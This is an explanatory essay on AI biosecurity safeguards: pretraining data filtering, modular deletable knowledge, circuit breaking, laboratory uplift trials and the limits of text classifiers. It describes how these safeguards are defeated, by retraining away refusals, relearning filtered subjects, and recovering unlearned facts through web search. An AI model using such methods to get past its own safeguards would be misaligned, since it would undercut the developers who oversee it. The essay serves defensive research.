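Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise, since a page about a hospital's budget may contain one paragraph on infectious disease. Removing the page to keep the model from learning that medicine also removes the budget information. Small passages spread across many pages can together teach a model something, as when OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

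Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. A classifier reads each token together with the text on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. In one version of the method, the training software ignores the model's predictions of the medical tokens, so the model never learns to produce them. In the other, it also replaces those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

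Replacing the tokens worked best. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained this way predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from two medical licensing and entrance exams, but did about as well as ordinary models on subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked open questions about health, they gave false answers, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

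In both types of filtering, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. That is encouraging for developers of large models, although the largest model tested was still very small, at 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. Their classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this also reduces the model's ability in other subjects to some extent.

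Filtering did better in their retraining test too, but by a smaller margin than in *Deep Ignorance*. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as one treated with RMU, while a model with the medical tokens replaced needed 13 times as many. Token filtering also made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, whereas the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

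### Storing a subject where it can be deleted

Any form of filtering produces a single model with fixed gaps in its knowledge. A developer who wants one version with virology for vetted laboratories and another without it for everyone else needs two pretraining runs. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that produces both versions from one run. The paper is joint work between AE Studio and Anthropic.

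GRAM adds small groups of extra parameters, called modules, to each layer of the network, one for each restricted subject. With four subjects, a layer that receives the numbers *h* computes

*output = C(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h)*

where *C* is the ordinary part of the layer, each *E* is a module, and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is on and always learns from it. The rest of the network takes part in the prediction but learns from the paper only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. If it learned nothing, the separation would be cleaner, but the model would be worse at virology when the module is on. On general text, the training software sometimes switches on a random module so that the rest of the network gets used to working with or without one.

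The team chose virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language, which stood in for specialised code. Each module can be turned on or off, so one run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. The main models had 800 million parameters, and the team also tested sizes from 50 million to 5 billion.

They measure how well a model predicts the next token and express the result as a share of the complete model's training. A model with the virology module off scores 0.60 if it predicts virology text as well as the complete model did 60% of the way through training. Even a perfect filter leaves a score above zero, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English. On this measure, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject at every size, and the model predicted general text nearly as well as before. Retraining on about half a million tokens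 restored about as little of the removed knowledge in the GRAM models as in the filtered ones, but it mostly reversed an unlearning method they also tested.

GRAM did better than filtering in an experiment where the team labelled only half of the training data. Filtering let the unlabelled virology through as general text and reached an average score of 0.85 on the subjects that should have been removed, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The team's unconfirmed explanation is that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of the learning from unlabelled text on that subject. GRAM's advantage could matter a lot in practice, since nobody can label the whole web accurately.

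Roland and colleagues did not measure whether deleting a module would stop a model from giving useful advice, which is a different ability from predicting text. They also don't know how the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant would affect the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

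Filtering training data has worked much less well for preventing bad behaviour than for removing knowledge. Maini et al. (2025) and Li et al. (2025) filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that after safety training the models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. Their explanation was that a model has to know what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it.

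To reconcile this with their own success in biology, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that filtering should work for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, because a model can get it only from a small share of documents. Filtering should fail for tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, because they don't depend on precise knowledge. For example, a model can be rude using words it learned from polite text.

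Some evidence supports this. O'Brien and colleagues tested the toxicity-filtered models from Maini's study and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out text about AI in the hope of getting better-behaved models, but the gains were marginal and shrank after later training. The researchers had already added favourable text about AI, so there may have been little left to gain. Rathi and Radford's success with refusals is also consistent with this. A model without medical training only has to detect that a question is full of unfamiliar words, which is much easier than detecting whether familiar words are toxic in combination.

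The part of the hypothesis about a small share of documents looks weaker. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus to filter out medicine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrower scientific topics. We would expect the opposite if rare knowledge were the easiest to remove. Filtering out a narrow topic probably fails because related topics remain, so a model can infer part of the missing knowledge from them or relearn it quickly. The details of the filter also matter, since the review mentions that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

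*Under the Influence* (2026), a small-scale study, has the result that least fits the hypothesis that facts are easier to remove than habits. When researchers removed the documents that supported particular facts, accuracy on those facts fell by only 3 to 4 points. When they removed the text that showed particular grammatical patterns, accuracy on nearly all of those patterns fell to chance or below in the larger training runs. The models were small, and the researchers think the multiple-choice format distorted some of the results, since the filtered model even did better on certain kinds of fact. This is only one study, but it suggests that removal depends on whether a filter can find all the text that teaches something, and that it may matter less whether that something is a fact or a habit.

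Current evidence suggests that a developer who wants to withhold a set of hazardous facts should expect to remove the field around them and make the model less useful in neighbouring fields. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of choice by developers of models for genetic and protein sequences, who left out large sets of viral data. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much worse their billion-parameter models became at finding the right answers in medicine and in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep. Filtering documents or tokens damaged biology about a third as much as medicine. When they added suppression during pretraining, the ratio fell to about a seventh.

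## Does removal still help when the model can look the facts up?

In most of the removal tests described so far, the model had to answer from memory. But many people now use models that search the web, read files and work through a problem over many steps, and such a model can pass on a hazardous fact it has just read. The value of removal then depends on how well the model can use unfamiliar material, and on how much of that material the user could have found alone.

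### The open-book experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The papers came from the same collection the team used in its retraining tests. The team asked for questions that an expert could answer without the abstract and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. The models answered each question both with and without the abstract.

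The filtered and unfiltered models all did well when given the abstract. Filtering removed facts, but a model learns to read from all of its training text, and more than 90% of that text remained.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes the same idea much further, applying it to general knowledge instead of hazards. It trained models on anonymised text so that they would hold almost no facts. Without a passage to consult, one 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 1.8% of the questions in a standard reading test, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary model of the same design. Models trained this way could still answer from a supplied passage, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 0.091 against 0.128 for ordinary models. Knowing little about a subject may therefore do little harm to a model's reading, at least when the answer is in the passage.

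The open-book test also made looking things up as easy as possible. The model was given the right source, which was one paragraph long, and the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had it. A real search might return a dozen long papers that disagree with each other and are full of terms the filter removed. A model that mistakes bone cysts for bacteria, as Rathi and Radford's did, would probably have trouble with those papers. But O'Brien's models were small, and larger models are much better at reading. Rathi and Radford expect larger models to learn a filtered subject from a few examples in the prompt, which is one reason they advise against using filtering as the only safeguard.

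### Scrambling the subject

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a method that acts on how a model processes a subject instead of on what it remembers. It is a kind of further training, and like RMU, the unlearning method, it changes the numbers a model computes partway through reading a text. Suppose the original model represents a piece of text at some layer as a list of numbers *h*, and the trained model represents the same text as *h′*. Circuit breaking has two aims:

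*h′ ≈ h* for harmless text, and *h′ · h = 0* for text on the restricted subject.

The dot in the second formula means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If *h* is (3, 4), then *h′* could be (−4, 3), because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The two lists are then at right angles, so the later layers, which learned to work with *h*, cannot use *h′*. O'Brien and colleagues did this at six layers by adding small sets of trainable parameters. In a variant, they also disturbed the model's internal numbers during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trained the model against it.

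Circuit breaking disrupts reading as well as recall, because the model has to process the supplied abstract through the same scrambled layers. Filtered models with circuit breaking were less able to answer the biology questions correctly, even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also held up better than filtering alone against some other prompt-based attacks. However, a model that can't process a paper on a restricted subject also can't summarise it for a vaccine researcher. General test scores barely changed, but those tests include little of that kind of work.

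Circuit breaking is a post-training method, though, and retraining wears away its protection. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on relevant papers and then supplied the abstract, none of their defences held, even in combination. This matters mainly for open-weight models, whose users can retrain them.

Unlearning has the same weakness when a model has tools. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) describes models that had unlearned facts about public figures and books but could recover them from a web search or a local copy of the text. In one example, a model is asked which collection of novellas marked Stephen King's major departure from horror. It gives the wrong title without tools, but finds the right one, *Different Seasons*, with web search. The paper's remedy is a second stage of training on how the model uses its tools. Afterwards the model sometimes doesn't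 search, or it searches and then asks the user for clarification instead of answering. This behavior is learned, much like a trained refusal, so it presumably offers little protection once someone else has the weights.

### What a searchable fact is worth

The open-book result may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that if a search tool can find the harmful information, the model probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool without the model. The chance of success with ordinary resources, *p₀*, already includes the help a person gets from facts that anyone can find.

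Removing an easily searchable fact from a model withholds almost nothing, whether or not the model can search. Filtering can only reduce uplift by removing facts that the model would otherwise have remembered and that are hard to find, such as those on pages that have gone offline, behind paywalls or buried in thousands of specialist papers. Giving the model a search tool doesn't undo the filtering of those facts.

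The footnote also leaves out the work that remains for someone with a search engine, who has to know which terms to type, choose between sources that disagree, combine their information and understand the result. A model can do all of that for its user, even when every fact involved is public.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects interact. Suppose a problem requires five facts, each from a different source, and one wrong fact makes the answer wrong. A novice working alone finds and correctly understands each fact 70% of the time. A filtered model with web search does so 95% of the time, and an unfiltered model, which can also use its memory, does so 97% of the time. Now suppose one of the five facts is hard to find. The novice and the filtered model each get it only 20% of the time, but the unfiltered model still gets it 97% of the time because it was in the training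 data.

| Who does the work | All five facts easy to find | One fact hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a search engine | 17% | 5% |
| Filtered model with web search | 77% | 16% |
| Unfiltered model with web search | 86% | 86% |

When all the facts are easy to find, filtering makes little difference, and the model still raises the chance of success from 17% to 77%. The footnote is wrong here, because the uplift comes from the model's work on the sources. When one fact is hard to find, filtering removes most of the benefit, but the filtered model still more than triples the novice's chance of success. The 97% for the obscure fact is on the high side for the unfiltered model, since models remember rare facts less reliably than common ones.

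Experiments with people give mixed results on how much this helps. Zhang and colleagues measured a fourfold gain on computer-based biology problems over novices who had the internet, so the models added a lot that search did not. But the Amazon study and the randomised laboratory trial found much less benefit. None of these studies compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so we can't tell how much of the help came from facts the model had memorised.

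O'Brien has since moved away from the footnote's argument. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he had given too much weight to the chatbots of mid-2025. He knows how to code and can look up anything he needs, yet he gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Coding is a favourable case, because an agent can write a program, run it and fix the errors by itself, whereas a biology agent that has read all the right papers still needs a person to do the lab work. Even so, his example is hard to reconcile with the idea that public information offers no uplift.

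### A filtered model with a web browser

The closest public test of a large model with both filtered biology data and a browser comes from OpenAI. Before the company released its open-weight gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to measure the worst an attacker could do with the larger one (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They trained away the model's refusals, then trained it further to do as well as possible on biology tasks while browsing the web.

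On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, the resulting model did about as well on average as OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biology. A model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The resulting model also scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, with browsing. It answered long written questions very well but was far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

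OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and roughly halved the amount of several biology data sets. To see whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model with similar general scores whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. They gave both models the same kind of training to stop them from refusing requests. The biology scores of gpt-oss were about what its general ability would predict, and the team concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". One possible benefit they saw was that an attacker might not gain much by feeding extra biology text back into the model.

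This is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. Halving the text about a subject is very different from removing it, since a model that reads about the subject five hundred times instead of a thousand will probably still know it. The two models also differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it, which makes it hard to say why one filter worked and another didn't. A cleaner test would give filtered and unfiltered versions of the same large model the same search tools and hard biology questions. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

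### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

Anthropic looked into filtering text about chemical and biological weapons out of its training data and decided against relying on it. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, explained why in a post on X. He saw the appeal of a safeguard that would hold even if someone jailbroke the model or stole its weights. But he said removing only the text directly about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do, and removing more had mixed results. Doing better would probably mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and he wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth the loss to science.

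Tool use was also part of the reasoning, since Wei expects the problem to get worse as models do their own research instead of relying on what they have learned. He said Anthropic also tried filtering "this kind of data", but that this didn't give enough assurance against misuse. It's unclear whether he meant text about doing research, records of models using tools or something else. Anthropic preferred its classifiers, which it can adapt to new threats and update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

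Wei found that narrow filtering had a small effect and broader filtering a mixed one, though he gave no numbers for either. His account of the harm to science is partly an estimate, because he described what further work would probably have required. He also predicted that tools would matter more over time. The open-book experiment lends this some support, since a filtered model could use a fact once it had the right passage, but nobody has published a measurement of how much a model's own searching makes up for a filter.

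The one filtering result Anthropic has published fits what Wei said. The filter Chen and colleagues tested left about two-thirds of the measurable knowledge in place, and a company that needs to be confident its model can't help build a weapon could fairly call that a small effect. It isn't clear whether Wei was describing the same experiments.

O'Brien welcomed the post but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a list of banned words or a filter with several stages, whether it had tested the models on textbook questions or on long tasks designed by experts, and whether it had run every experiment or extrapolated from simpler ones. Developers often leave such questions open. When *Deep Ignorance* came out in 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining text, but none had given precise details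 of what they removed or how they checked the result.

He also thought that small adjustments to the method could matter a lot. In his project, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless biology knowledge. Anthropic may have overestimated the harm to science if it deleted text without replacing it. His evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of a small model, though, and a frontier model that loses a little advanced biology could lose much more of its usefulness to a working scientist.

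O'Brien suggested reducing that drawback in another way, by pretraining one model on filtered text and making two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, while registered biologists would get one trained further on the missing material. This avoids a second pretraining run, the expense that led Anthropic to call filtering "a blunt instrument". It relies on filtered models being able to learn the missing subject from enough text, which an attacker who can train the model could also exploit. A developer that hosts its model could use the open-book result similarly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use information only when it is working for a trusted user.

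Another participant in the discussion argued that even a perfect filter would be redundant. If a model with no hazardous knowledge can still get it by searching and reasoning, the developer has to train the model not to do so or monitor it, and a developer who can do either reliably doesn't need the filter. The argument is sound if the other safeguards are reliable, but real classifiers miss some attacks. A filter can therefore still reduce what an attacker gains from getting past them, mainly by withholding facts that are hard to find. It also keeps those facts out of stolen weights, which no classifier can do.

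### When the weights are public

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on classifiers. The developer of a hosted model can screen the pages it retrieves or switch off its search tool for some subjects. Once the weights are public, users choose which tools and documents to connect and can retrain the model, so they can combine the two attacks that defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. Copies also spread quickly. Casper and colleagues noted that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month.

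Filtering is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but also less sufficient. O'Brien made the first point in his reply to Wei, and by the autumn of 2026 he was more worried about the second. He wrote that his 2025 paper had been too optimistic, and that a robust safeguard would have to stop a model from learning the subject later or reasoning about it from supplied text. He doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build one, and he worries that developers will treat filtering as enough.

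Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, is about to release a much larger open-weight model trained on filtered data, in this case for cybersecurity rather than biology. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping its general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor, and nobody has independently verified the figures. Moonshot plans to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. Outside researchers will then be able to measure how much of the difference remains after retraining the model and adding tools of their choice.

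## How much do AI models help with hands-on laboratory skill?

Some biosecurity scholars think the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is practical skill learned at the laboratory bench, not the written information that a web search can find. If they are right, a model that only recites facts adds little risk, so the risk depends mainly on how much of that skill a model can supply.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

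Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an associate professor at George Mason University, made this case in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), she argues that policymakers wrongly think of biological weapons as if they were nuclear ones. The main problem for a biological programme is getting the knowledge, not scarce materials as it is for a nuclear one. Even a thorough understanding of a microbe's civilian uses doesn't easily carry over to weapons work.

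In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on past weapons programmes in which even governments with ample resources ran into practical difficulties and failed. The best-known failure outside government is that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. It had money and scientifically trained members, but its earlier attempts at biological attacks failed.

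These failures are hard to interpret, because programmes also collapse through bad management, secrecy and politics. The subtitle of her book lists organisation alongside expertise. The failures also happened before anyone could ask a language model for help, so they are evidence that the barrier was high but don't show how much of it a model removes.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI give too much weight to knowledge that people can write down, and too little to tacit knowledge and the work of joining the stages of a project together. A group could manage every stage separately and still fail to get from one to the next.

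### What models can put into words

Others think hands-on skill is a lower barrier than it looks, because people can describe much more of a skill than they usually do. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. Drawing on this case and on past efforts to document work with viruses, they list factors that make technical projects succeed and that a language model can explain.

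The Norwegian case is a single success with chemicals, which are more forgiving than living cells. It is good evidence that a determined person can sometimes learn practical work without a teacher, but it happened long before chatbots existed, so we can learn little from it about how much a model would add.

Troubleshooting questions test this skill more directly, since experienced scientists answer them partly by remembering what went wrong in their own experiments. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. In the format that later studies use, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would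 be right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.2%. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outscored 94% of them on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Zhang and colleagues used the same test to measure how much models help people with no background in biology. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered six sets of written questions over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. On the virology test, they scored 5.1% with only the internet, no better than guessing, and 27.7% with the models. On a similar test about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%, while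 experts scored 31.0%.

The very low scores with the internet alone matter for the argument about tacit knowledge because they suggest the answers are hard to find by searching, at least for people who don't know what to search for.

Accuracy across all the tasks rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

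These results do not show that novices have overtaken experts. Only ten people took the written tests, and they had ample time, whereas the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models also did better alone than with a novice on most of the tests, which suggests that much of their ability did not carry over into the novices' answers. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and novices with models 25.3%.

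A separate group of 47 people who could program did longer tasks on a computer. In one, a virology design exercise, the organisers gave everyone the research paper that the task was based on. The advantage of having a model disappeared, with scores of 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because models are good at finding the right source, which participants already had. This result is less reliable than the others because the instructions contained an error and the models sometimes refused to help.

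### A trial at the bench

All of these tests took place on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of the same question in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience came to a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests can't explain the results.

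The participants had five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three formed the core series of steps. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

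Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone. The model group appeared to do better on individual tasks. In that group, 68.8% learned to keep cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they learned about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). A larger share of the model group also completed each of the 22 smaller steps tracked, except the final step of the DNA task.

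Scientists usually learn to keep cells alive from a mentor, because it takes sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. More than half of the novices learned it in eight weeks from the internet and practice, without a teacher. Some tacit laboratory skills are evidently much easier to acquire than others.

Because only nine people finished the core sequence, the team estimated the effect another way, by fitting a statistical model to all five tasks after seeing the results. The model accounts for differences in participants' skill and task difficulty, and uses the results from each task to sharpen the estimates for the others. The estimated effect is that having AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability that AI models help at all is 85.5%.

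### What the trial can rule out

An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 covers a modest harm, no effect, and more than a doubling. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities because far fewer people finished than anyone had predicted:

| Completing the core sequence | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
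| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The organisers calculated afterwards that, with so few people finishing, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, explains that they made the conditions hard on purpose. The difficulty left few finishers to compare, so the nearly equal result is only weak evidence that the models made no difference.

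The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If models had made these novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold uplift.

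A doubling of the chance of success at the practical stage, as in the invented three-stage project, is well within the interval. The trial gives no sign that the factor of 1.42 for a single task compounds over a longer project, since the same statistical model's estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But participants worked on the tasks separately, with the materials and equipment already provided, and the DNA task was simpler than it would be in a real project. The trial didn't test whether a person could set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and connect the stages, which is where scholars who stress tacit knowledge think much of the difficulty lies.

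The trial also provides no direct evidence about specialists or well-funded teams. In METR's account, one of the trial's organisers expects trials of these groups to be much harder to run, partly because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

### Why good answers did not become good experiments

The novices' lack of practical skill is the obvious explanation for the gap between the written tests and the bench, but the models' advice was also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial from SecureBio and RAND, found these errors by examining the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before any bench work, participants had to decide which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. Anyone can do this at a computer, so it should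 have suited the models well.

The original analysis recorded 56 people as having asked for the right pieces, of whom only 12, about one in five, went on to make the correct products. This low rate doesn't only reflect practical skill, because many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method. The 12 successes are 41% of that group.

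Bench work was still a real obstacle, because more than half of the people with a correct plan failed. Their 41% success rate is also probably too high for everyone else, since people who planned correctly may have been better at the bench as well. Still, if all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. Bad advice may have prevented as many successes in the AI group as poor bench skills did.

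Errors like these matter less in a written test, where experts write the questions and include the relevant details and correct terms. A novice may not know which details matter, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written requests much worse than newer ones. A novice may also spend a week acting on a bad suggestion that an expert would reject.

Laboratory work also requires many correct answers in a row. Small error rates compound, as in Sharma and colleagues' model of a project with many steps, so an AI model can answer single questions well and still fail to guide someone through a whole procedure.

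Some of the help participants needed was hard to get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show careful hand movements. The models could interpret photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to keep their cells alive.

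The trial may understate what a malicious user could do, because its participants were still learning how to use the models and couldn't study outside the sessions. METR also notes that other people may spend months building tools that make a model more useful. On the other hand, real attackers would not be given an equipped laboratory.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work in November 2026. Part of the reason is that they are slow and expensive. According to METR, the 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker written tests that developers use for each release.

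The best available evidence suggests that newer models would help novices more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025. In an August 2026 statement quoted by Hindustan Times, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. Correcting the planning mistakes would remove one obstacle, but it's unclear how many more people would finish, because they would still have to do the bench work.

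Scores on troubleshooting questions are no longer very informative, since models outscored experts on them in 2025. The scores also aren't always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used only the 107 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test that don't need images, on which experts scored 21.1%. This leaves out the 172 questions that do need images, more than 60% of the test, even though scientists often find out that something has gone wrong by looking at cells or a gel.

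*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested how well AI agents choose the next step in a research project. It gave them the records of 20 real drug discovery and genomics projects up to the point where the laboratory had to make that choice, then compared their choices with the laboratory's. (It is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues used.) GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the other three agents met between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge.

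That weakness matters most to a novice, who can't supply the hint. But the test is small, and each agent attempted each task only once. It also treats the laboratory's own decision as the right answer, when another choice might have worked equally well.

OpenAI has a similar concern that older tests drew on charts and images scientists had selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work includes many failed experiments and ambiguous images. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data.

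An AI agent that controls laboratory equipment could reduce the need for human skill instead of teaching it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, work that would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples and recover from its own mistakes without guidance after the start. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which a state or a well-funded group might have but a novice would not.

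## Can either safeguard tell dangerous laboratory help from routine help?

As models get better at laboratory work, developers have more reason to withhold that help from attackers, but withholding it from everyone else also does more harm. Requests from the two groups are hard to tell apart because a laboratory problem looks much the same whoever has it. A vaccine researcher and an attacker whose cells keep dying, or whose experiments yield too little protein, could use identical words to describe what they did and saw and ask what to change.

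Knowing which organism is involved also isn't enough to tell dangerous help from routine help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Developing medicines can raise the same problem. To develop captopril, a treatment for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

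### What the wording of a question can reveal

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the problem precise. In terms of odds, it is

*odds of harm after reading = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio*

where

*likelihood ratio = P(text | attacker) / P(text | honest user)*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an attacker is to send a given text than an honest user is. A ratio of 1 means the text doesn't change the odds that its sender is an attacker.

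Suppose attackers send one biology request for every 100,000 that honest users send (all the numbers here are invented). Half of the attackers' requests are about virology, compared with 0.5% of the honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the odds that a virology request comes from an attacker are 1 to 1,000. Now suppose the request is about a culture that won't grow, a problem that attackers and honest virologists ask about equally often. The likelihood ratio for this detail is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000, and the text is enough to identify the request's subject but not its purpose.

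This puts a limit on every classifier that sees only the text, however large it is and however well its developer trains it. If each possible question is equally likely from an attacker and from an honest virologist, any rule for blocking questions will block the same share of both groups. A rule that stops 90% of the attackers' questions also stops 90% of the virologists'. More generally, if no question is more than *R* times as likely to come from an attacker, then

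*share of attackers' questions blocked ≤ R × share of honest questions blocked*

With *R* = 2, a classifier that catches 90% of attackers' questions must block at least 45% of honest users' questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer chemistry questions, but such improvement is possible only where harmful and harmless questions differ.

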